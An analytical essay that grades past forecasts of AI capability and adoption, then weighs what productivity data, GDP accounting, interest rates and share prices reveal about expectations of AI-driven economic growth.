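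Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, so the average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

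AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* argues that participants' forecasts were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" indicate human-level AI in 2030, the median participant's expected date. But it also reports that participants who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the year's progress about as well as the others. Accuracy on the benchmarks therefore gives no reason to prefer 2030 to a later date.

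### The expert panel's forecasts of capability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel generally holds moderate views on AI's importance and on human-level AI, but it has made some much larger errors. In August and September 2025, its members estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one by then. The median estimate was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. OpenAI's AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline.

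If we count that as a "yes", the panel's Brier score is 0.63. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the article's title, gave 40% and scores 0.36. Almost everyone else also expected this to take longer than it did. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median answer to *when will ai solve a millennium problem* (2024) was December 2035, though that question requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

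The official answer to the panel's question may still be "no". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so it can't recognise the proof before late 2028. It took seven years to recognise the one earlier solution, and the same delay this time would mean 2033. Mayland had read these rules and gave only 2% for 2027. Under the rules, his score for that forecast will be almost perfect, even though AI solved a problem before 2027 began. The rules may also explain some of the panel's caution about 2030, so its 20% forecast is not purely a measure of what it thought AI could do.

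The benchmark forecasts have fewer such complications:

- For FrontierMath, the median expert expected the best AI to score 75% by the end of 2030. Todd reports 94% by September 2026.
- For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so that was five correct answers, and one more or fewer would have changed the score by seven points.

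The panel also forecast the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating each AI's success rate to how long the tasks take people. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the AI succeeds 80% of the time. A three-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks by how long skilled people need for them, and the AI itself may need only a few minutes.

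In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what it would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. In October, Todd thought his own forecast of 6 hours by the end of the year was on track. That would be almost twice what the panel expected.

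METR changed the test in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The updated test includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, AI systems designed new tests for METR's researchers, who considered none of the designs useful. In another, AI graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The panel's largest errors were on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so those errors do not show that the panel underestimated AI's judgement by as much.

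### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

The best-known failed forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

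The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That was 29 years late, and it took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had allowed. A computer proved the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra, in 1996, but AI did not begin solving famous problems in large numbers until 2026. The prediction that machines would be able to do any work a human can do has still not come true.

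In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists are still in demand. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, which is one part of a radiologist's job. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by the following year. Murphy and colleagues estimate that driverless cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Waymo, a Tesla competitor, provided almost all of those trips.

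AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public claims. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the forecast of an Olympiad gold medal was right. The misses were Hinton's claim, Dario Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code, Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

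| Claim | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1968 | 1997 |
| Machines able to do any human work (Simon) | 1985 | Not yet |
| A million robotaxis (Musk) | 2020 | Missed by a wide margin |
| AI better than radiologists (Hinton) | 2021 | Useful on images, but hospitals still need radiologists |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | 2025 | Late |
| AI agents join the workforce (Altman) | 2025 | Disputed |
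| AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem (Demis Hassabis) | Mid-2026 | September 2026 |

A score of one in five is too harsh on company leaders. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing claims, which are more likely to be extreme, and claims with early dates are settled sooner than those with cautious dates. Some of the grades are also debatable. By September 2025, Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year, so software companies could reasonably say that agents had joined their workforce. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei's claim therefore seems to have come true late for those companies, although they are not typical employers of programmers.

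Hassabis did better than the panel. Early in 2025, he said his company might be about a year and a half from solving a Millennium Prize Problem. A competitor solved one about 20 months later. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests assuming that something a company leader expects in six months will take six to 18 months.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted very rapid progress in AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. At 65%, a development that the scenario places two years away would take about three.

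That percentage depends a lot on the method. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. METR's time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in one version of their forecast, but at only 66% of the pace in the version they had published in a graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion.

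### Base rates for predictions about technology

People remember famous failed forecasts because they failed, so a base rate should come from forecasts collected for other reasons. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried this in their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. They analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. A date in that range is soon enough to attract interest, but far enough away that the forecaster will seldom have to answer for it.

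People often cite the paper for another finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported in 2016 that a spreadsheet error had produced this result, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering at 15 to 25 years is a reason to distrust round numbers in that range, but it doesn't show that experts know nothing.

Every prediction in the collection that had come due by 2012 had failed, since nobody had built human-level AI. Those predictions would have failed however good the predictions with later dates were, so the collection can't show whether the typical date was too early or too late.

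Lists of many different technologies are more informative. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that judges rated fewer than half as good and timely predictions, but the figure for computers and communications was about 80%. Kahn and Wiener were right about much of computing because its costs were already falling steadily and they could extend the trend.

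Predictions about the more distant future are also less accurate. Volunteers organised by Armstrong graded predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. They judged roughly half of his predictions for 2009 to be true, but more than half of those for 2019 to be false.

These records suggest a starting probability between 50% and 80% for a claim that a specific computing technology will arrive within a few decades. The probability should be much lower for a claim that machines will do all human work by a given date, because every such claim whose date has passed has failed. Neither starting point is a reason to lower a survey's median forecast, because survey medians reflect the views of ordinary participants rather than the boldest ones, and since 2022 they have mostly underestimated AI capability.

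### Do experts underrate capability and overrate adoption?

Many people say that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly people will use it. The record gives some support to the first claim. This section discusses 13 group forecasts of capability from the 2022 tournament, the AI 2025 survey and the expert panel. Ten were too low or very probably will be, two were nearly right (RE-Bench, and FrontierMath in the AI 2025 survey), and one was too high (SWE-bench).

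Those 13 count as far fewer than 13 independent tests, because they cover only about four years and largely the same kind of AI. Experts have underestimated capability during a period of unusually fast progress, but they don't always do so. Simon and Minsky were experts too, and they overestimated it.

The forecasts in the second half of the summary were less accurate. The AI 2025 survey underestimated revenue by almost half. In 2025 the panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that the two companies had already reached $100 billion by July.

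In a third case, forecasters also underestimated AI use, but they overestimated its growth. Todd reports that most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Their forecast was too low because the survey had shown them a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which the researchers behind it later revised to about 4.1%. The panel thus expected use to double, but it rose by about 40%.

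Most of the clear overestimates of adoption come from individuals, such as Musk on robotaxis and Hinton on radiologists. Both forecasts involved replacing workers, which requires approval, insurance and a system that can handle rare cases. Forecasters have tended to overestimate this kind of adoption and underestimate the adoption of tools like chatbots, which a company can subscribe to in an afternoon without dismissing anybody or asking a regulator.

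One of the panel's forecasts will soon test this. In 2025 the median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, which would require their share to triple every year from 0.27%. Mayland expected it to double every year and forecast 2.2%. He thinks experts pay too little attention to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city. If the actual share is close to 2%, it will be the first good example from a survey that supports the common summary.

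### From capability to growth

It would be convenient if the people who forecast AI's capabilities best were also the best guides to its effect on growth. There is no direct evidence either way, because nobody has yet scored the same people on both. The closest tests give little encouragement:

- In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.
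- In the AI 2025 survey, people with early and late dates for human-level AI were about equally accurate.
- Murphy and colleagues compared the past accuracy of members of the public with their forecasts about AI. The correlations ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, and more accurate people expected slower progress on some questions and faster progress on others.

There is also good reason to expect a weak link, because two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean for a hospital or a bank. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil. Much of their disagreement about timing is over how closely benchmarks track real progress, so benchmark results can't settle it.

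Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds a similar divide in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its technical forecasts mostly held up, including chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning, followed by agents. Kokotajlo was mostly wrong about politics and culture. Extending a trend works well for computing power and benchmark scores, which have risen smoothly for years, but there is no comparable trend for how legislators or customers will react.

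Someone with a good record of forecasting AI capabilities therefore deserves extra weight on questions such as whether AI will match human researchers by 2030. But that record gives little reason to trust their forecast of whether economic growth would then be 3.5% or 30%.

Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026 have been right so far, and Todd, who expects rapid progress, is one of them. This doesn't favour the sceptics much, since almost everyone made the same forecast. Most of the figures people disagree about can't be scored yet.

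| Forecast | When it can be scored | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: US unemployment could reach 10–20% | 2030 | "Could" gives no probability |
| Median economist: US growth of 2.5% in 2025–29 | 2030 | A recession could matter more than AI |
| Korinek and colleagues: three scenarios for 2030 | 2030 | The scenarios have no probabilities |
| MacAskill and Moll: bet on 15% growth | By early 2034 | None, but it tests only one threshold |
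| Acemoglu: TFP up 0.66% in ten years | About 2034 | The effect may be too small to detect |
| Goldman Sachs: 1.5 points of productivity growth | No fixed date | The ten years begin after widespread adoption |
| Median economist: 3.5% growth if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | It counts only if rapid progress occurs |

Conditional forecasts are especially hard to score because the condition may never be met. If rapid AI progress has a 10% chance of happening, there is a 90% chance that economists' forecasts of its effects can't be checked.

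The first useful test of whether the forecasters who were least surprised by the Olympiad were also more accurate about the economy should come in 2030, when another group of questions from the 2022 tournament is due. These include the share of US GDP that comes from software and information services, the share of adults in rich countries who are in the workforce, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would say so, and experts gave 9%.

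## Checking forecasts against economic data and market prices

Nobody can check most forecasts of AI's economic effects before 2030, but statisticians publish figures on investment, jobs and productivity every few months, and bond prices change every day. These data are useful for identifying false claims about the present, but less useful for predicting the future.

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists who found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, also document a boom in data-centre investment and small effects on jobs. US productivity growth has picked up, but they think this is mostly for reasons that predate generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), summarises their figures:

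| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Planned investment in new US data centres | Over $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024 |
| Workers who use AI at work | Over 40% by early 2026 |
| Workers who use it at work every day | About 10% |
| Firms that use AI | About 20% in the Census Bureau's survey, 58 to 78% in others |
| Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations | Down 16% relative to other workers |

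Surveys give different figures for how many firms use AI because their questions and samples differ. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses used AI. A firm may count as a user even if only one manager occasionally uses a chatbot to edit an email, so the share of workers who use AI daily is more informative.

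Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed US executives and found that they tended to perceive larger gains than their firms' accounts showed. The gains came more from innovation and extra demand than from cutting costs, so forecasts based only on savings in existing tasks would miss much of them.

The 16% fall in young people's employment is relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed occupations. It mostly reflects less hiring, not mass layoffs. If the affected group made up 2% of all workers, a 16% fall would remove about 0.3% of jobs, too few to notice in national employment figures.

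### Growth from building AI

Building data centres and using AI both add to GDP, but only the second shows that AI is useful. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, projects more than $800 billion for 2026. He expects US investment in AI infrastructure to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than in the country's canal, railway, electricity, highway or telecoms booms. That would require enough power stations and equipment, but the wait for some gas turbines has already grown from two years to more than five.

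Much less of this spending ends up in American GDP, which is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

If a company spends $100 on a data centre in the United States, including $75 on imported chips, investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $75, so US GDP rises by $25. Imports are subtracted because investment includes the chips, which were not produced in the United States. The chips count towards the GDP of the countries that made them.

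Jason Furman, a former White House economist, applied this reasoning to the whole boom using the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts current spending at about 2.5% of GDP, of which 1.3% is above the trend of 2015–2022. He assumes that 75% of the extra spending goes on imports:

$$1.3\% \times (1 - 0.75) \approx 0.3\%$$

In his full simulation, GDP is also about 0.3% higher than it would have been. Adding the effect of the stock-market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, doubles this to 0.6%. The 0.3% depends heavily on how much of the spending goes on imports. Carollo and colleagues estimate that only about half does, which would raise the figure to about 0.65%.

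These are effects on the level of GDP. The extra spending began in mid-2024, so a 0.3% gain amounts to less than 0.15 percentage points of growth a year. Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so if companies kept spending the same share of GDP on data centres, the building would add nothing more to growth.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reports an estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that is roughly ten times Furman's annual figure. The article doesn't explain his method. Imports alone can't account for the gap, because even if every chip had been made in the U.S., the extra spending Furman measures would have added only about 0.6 points a year. Slok may be counting more kinds of investment or measuring a shorter period.

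A building boom also has drawbacks for the rest of the economy. Furman finds that other private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. In November, Federal Reserve Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that the building was already pushing up demand and inflation, while any relief from higher productivity would come only later (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

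Furman's model implies that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. That slowdown would mainly show that companies had stopped building, although sceptics would probably treat it as proof that AI had failed.

### What the productivity figures can show

Growth from using AI should appear as higher productivity. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the latest quarterly growth at an annual rate. Over the whole year to that quarter, productivity rose only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%. In March, the Bureau reported that productivity had grown by an average of 2.2% a year since the current business cycle began at the end of 2019. Growth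 in the latest year was therefore slightly below the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release.

GDP has also grown steadily, at about 2.5% a year for three years, while the number of jobs has hardly grown, according to San Francisco Fed research cited in *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026). Productivity has therefore risen, but AI need not be the cause. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points to changes in immigration and in the mix of jobs, which can raise average output per worker even if nobody works differently.

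The Economist also suggests a quick form of the task-based calculation, starting from the 41% of workers who use AI. If they use it for 10% of their work and get 25% more done, the total gain is

$$0.41 \times 0.10 \times 0.25 \approx 1\%$$

The last two inputs are only illustrations. Spread over three years, this gain would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Revisions to a single quarter's figure can be much larger. For the last quarter of 2025, the bureau first reported growth of 2.8% (Used Car News, *Productivity Jumped in Q4*), then revised it to 1.8% (Used Car News, *Productivity Increased in Q4*).

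The economist Alex Imas, who doubts that growth will soon reach double digits, wrote in March 2026 that large upward revisions to productivity showed signs of gains from AI (Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). But the bureau had raised productivity because it lowered its estimate of hours worked, while its estimate of output did not change. Growth since then has been ordinary, so the evidence for his view is weaker now than when he wrote.

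A rough calculation shows which forecasts the national figures can test. Suppose quarterly productivity growth, at an annual rate, varies around its average with a standard deviation of 3 points, and everyone knows that normal growth is 2%. An increase of Δ points is twice its standard error after

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 3}{\Delta}\right)^2 \text{ quarters}$$

| Forecast | Approximate extra growth per year | Time before it stands out |
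|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 points | 900 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1 point | 9 years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 points | 4 years |
| Substantial scenario in 2030 | 3.4 points | 9 months |
| Extreme scenario in 2030 | 13.4 points | One quarter |

In practice it would take longer, because nobody knows exactly what growth would have been without AI. Almost any official series will still show double-digit growth if it arrives, but national figures will never let us distinguish the effect Acemoglu forecasts from zero, however long we wait.

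Comparing industries is more promising. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, group industries by their exposure to AI. Information, finance and professional services are highly exposed, while construction, transport and hospitality are not. Productivity is growing faster in the exposed industries, but the trends in all the groups have been fairly consistent over time, so the lead itself isn't evidence of an AI effect, though a widening lead would be.

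Technology companies are a poor place to look for this effect. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics inferred from rising output and falling employment in the information and communication industries that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth" (Fortune, 2026). But these industries also sell AI, and AI companies now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. Higher productivity at a bank or law firm that buys AI would be much better evidence that AI is useful.

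### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offered a reason why a valuable new technology might not raise measured productivity at first. Companies have to invest in things that statisticians mostly don't count, such as retraining, reorganisation and experiments (Barr, 2026, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*). Measured productivity dips during this stage and rises strongly afterwards, in a J-shaped curve.

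Suppose an accounting firm has 100 staff who each do $100,000 of work a year. For one year, five of them stop serving clients and redesign the firm's procedures around AI. Measured output falls from $10 million to $9.5 million, so productivity appears to fall 5%. If the new procedures are worth the $500,000 of client work the firm gave up, true output hasn't changed.

The next year all 100 serve clients again, and the better procedures raise output to $10.8 million. Measured productivity jumps almost 14%, although true output rose only 8%. Part of that 8% is a return on the earlier investment, but the accounts omit that investment, so its whole return appears as TFP.

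For a whole economy, the error in output growth during the early stage is roughly

$$\text{measured growth} - \text{true growth} \approx -s\,(g_I - g_Y)$$

where *s* is hidden investment as a share of output, *g_I* is its growth rate and *g_Y* is the growth rate of measured output. If hidden investment is 1% of output and grows 40% a year while output grows 2%, measured growth is about 0.4 points too low. Once hidden investment grows no faster than output, this error disappears. A J-curve could therefore hide a moderate gain for a few years, but it could not hide growth of 10%.

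Brynjolfsson believes the United States is leaving the dip. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) reports his view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering a "harvest phase". The revised official figure for productivity growth in 2025 is 2.1%, about the same as the average since 2019, so the data do not yet clearly show a speedup.

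A technology that does little would also leave productivity flat, and money that companies wasted on it would look much like hidden investment. Several observations could help to tell the two apart:

- **Early adopters recover first.** *AI to Boost U.S. Productivity by 0.9% Annually Over the Next Decade* describes research by Christina McElheran in which heavy use of AI temporarily lowered firms' productivity by 1 to 2%, followed by better sales, employment and productivity. This is what a J-curve predicts, although firms that fail during the dip can drop out of such comparisons and make the recovery look too good.
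- **Firms are really reorganising.** If a company has bought chatbots and changed nothing else, it has little hidden investment to explain its disappointing results.
- **Exposed industries pull ahead.** A J-curve implies that the gap between the industries Soto and colleagues compare should eventually widen.

Anyone who relies on the J-curve should also say when the upswing is due. Without a date, every bad year can count as part of the dip. Data could refute, for example, a claim that by 2032 productivity growth will have sped up by at least one percentage point more in exposed industries than elsewhere.

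### Nordhaus's tests

In 2021, William Nordhaus published a set of tests for whether the economy was approaching a singularity, and it was far from meeting most of them. He reasoned that if machines were becoming good enough substitutes for people to make growth explode, some changes should be visible beforehand, such as capital earning a growing share of income and productivity accelerating. The table applies his main tests to recent US figures.

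| Sign of an approaching acceleration | Recent figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | 2.1% in the latest year, 2.2% on average since 2019 | Not met |
| Growth in real pay keeps rising | Hourly pay up about 2.9% a year before inflation | Not met |
| Capital earns a growing share of income | Labour's share at a record low of 53% | Met, but slowly |
| Investment grows faster than output | Business investment at its highest share of GDP since 1982 | Met |
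| Computing makes up a growing share of investment | Data-centre spending up, other private investment down | Met |
| People spend a growing share on information goods as prices fall | Prices of information equipment and media up almost 8% in a year | Unclear |

The pay figure follows from the third-quarter productivity release. Labour costs per unit of output fell 0.7% while output per hour rose 3.6%, so pay per hour must have risen about 2.9%. Inflation was above the Federal Reserve's 2% target, so hourly pay rose less than 1% after inflation.

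The tests on investment come out much better than they could have before the AI boom. But companies could produce those results by building data centres, even if nobody used them profitably. The tests of productivity and real pay, which measure what people get from the technology, are still negative. The shift of income from labour to capital is also slow. Even if labour's share fell by a full percentage point every year, it would still be 43% in 2036.

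Nordhaus's tests would give useful warning of a gradual acceleration in growth, but much less warning of a sudden one. A data series that changes slowly until machines can replace most workers may not look unusual until growth has already risen sharply.

### What interest rates imply about expected growth

Investors in long-term bonds have to think about the next 30 years, and they lose money if they are wrong. In theory, the interest rates they accept reveal how much growth they expect. The usual rule is

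$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person and *ρ* is people's impatience. The number *γ* measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. Economists often set it at 1, meaning that someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.

If impatience is 1%, *γ* is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate should be 3%. If they expect growth of 10%, it should be 11%, so 8 extra points of growth add 8 points to the interest rate. With a *γ* of 2, they would add 16 points. The rate rises because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more.

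Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied this rule to AI. They argued that the prospect of a catastrophe would raise interest rates too, because people save less if they may not live to use the money. But real interest rates at maturities of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

The argument is strong against the claim that investors confidently expect a boom. It is weaker against the claim that they give one a modest chance. Suppose growth will be 2% for ten years, after which it may jump to 10% for the next 20. With the same 1% impatience and a *γ* of 1, the rule implies these yields on a 30-year bond:

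| Chance of the boom | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 100% | 8.3% |

A 20% chance of an economic boom raises long-term bond yields by much less than 20% of the amount a certain boom would. Investors who buy bonds as protection care mainly about the future without a boom, when they would be poorer and the payments would be worth more to them. A long-term yield of 3 or 4% therefore doesn't rule out a 20% chance of explosive growth, particularly as nobody knows people's impatience (how much they prefer consuming now to consuming later) to within half a percentage point.

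Short-term rates are no closer to the levels a boom would imply. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve's policy rate was between 3.75% and 4%, and inflation was above 2%, so the real rate was below 2%. But that rate mostly reflects the central bank's response to current inflation. Yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices, are a better guide to the long term.

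### Why yields fell when new models came out

Many things affect interest rates, so their changes when news about AI arrives can be more informative than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases by four AI companies between November 2022 and December 2025. Under the simple rule, good news about AI should have raised long-term yields. Instead, yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS fell and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that counted as good news about AI progress, based on a crowdsourced forecast.

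Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?*, estimate that 10- to 30-year yields typically fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point after the AI releases of 2023 and 2024. In the example above, a fall that size would mean that investors had lowered their estimate of the chance of a boom by 3 or 4 percentage points. It would be odd for them to do that just after learning that AI was improving faster than expected.

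*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the finance researchers Howard Kung and James Paron, also questions whether the falls mean lower growth expectations. Fear could also explain them. The rule treats the whole population as one person who will certainly share in the growth, but an accountant who thinks AI may double average incomes and eliminate her own job has good reason to save more. If millions of people do the same, interest rates fall. The investment company PIMCO likewise thinks AI could lower real rates through precautionary saving, even if it eventually raises growth.

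This effect could be large enough to cancel the usual one. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, who models AI that can automate most human work. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the real return on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If the model is right, low bond yields are very weak evidence of whether investors expect explosive growth.

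But such a high return on shares would make share prices low compared with the profits investors expect. Anyone using Maresca's model to explain today's low yields therefore also has to explain the boom in AI shares, which might be due to enormous expected profits.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that the value of an extra dollar in the future also depends on what kind of growth AI brings. If AI makes existing goods abundant, an extra dollar will matter less. If it leads to an expensive treatment that adds 20 healthy years to people's lives, an extra dollar may matter more, and people would want to save for the treatment.

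Investors may also not be paying attention. Even those confident of a boom might hesitate to bet on it with 30-year bonds, since they could lose money for years before being proved right. The movements in yields around model releases are evidence against complete inattention, but not against widespread misjudgement. The movements may also depend on which releases researchers study. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields move in one direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download, and in the opposite direction after releases of closed models. The overall effect could therefore be smaller than Andrews and Farboodi's results suggest.

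Long-term real yields could rise for reasons other than explosive growth. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up by itself. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that lower investment in housing is offsetting this for now. A rise of half a percentage point could easily come from a change in that balance, but a rise of five points, with no surge in inflation risk or government borrowing to explain it, would be strong evidence that investors expected a transformation.

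### Quantum share prices

Unlike bond yields, which at least depend on the growth of the whole economy, the share price of a quantum computing company depends only on the profits that company might make. If investors value a company at $10 billion and want a 5% return, they need it to earn about $500 million a year on average, or roughly 0.0015% of US GDP.

Share prices also leave out most of what customers would gain, and they react strongly to opinion. Jensen Huang's remark about "very useful" machines sent quantum shares down, although he had announced no new experiment or calculation. Because the industry's revenue is still so small, a change in investors' mood can move these prices far more than any new evidence about what quantum computers would be worth to the economy.
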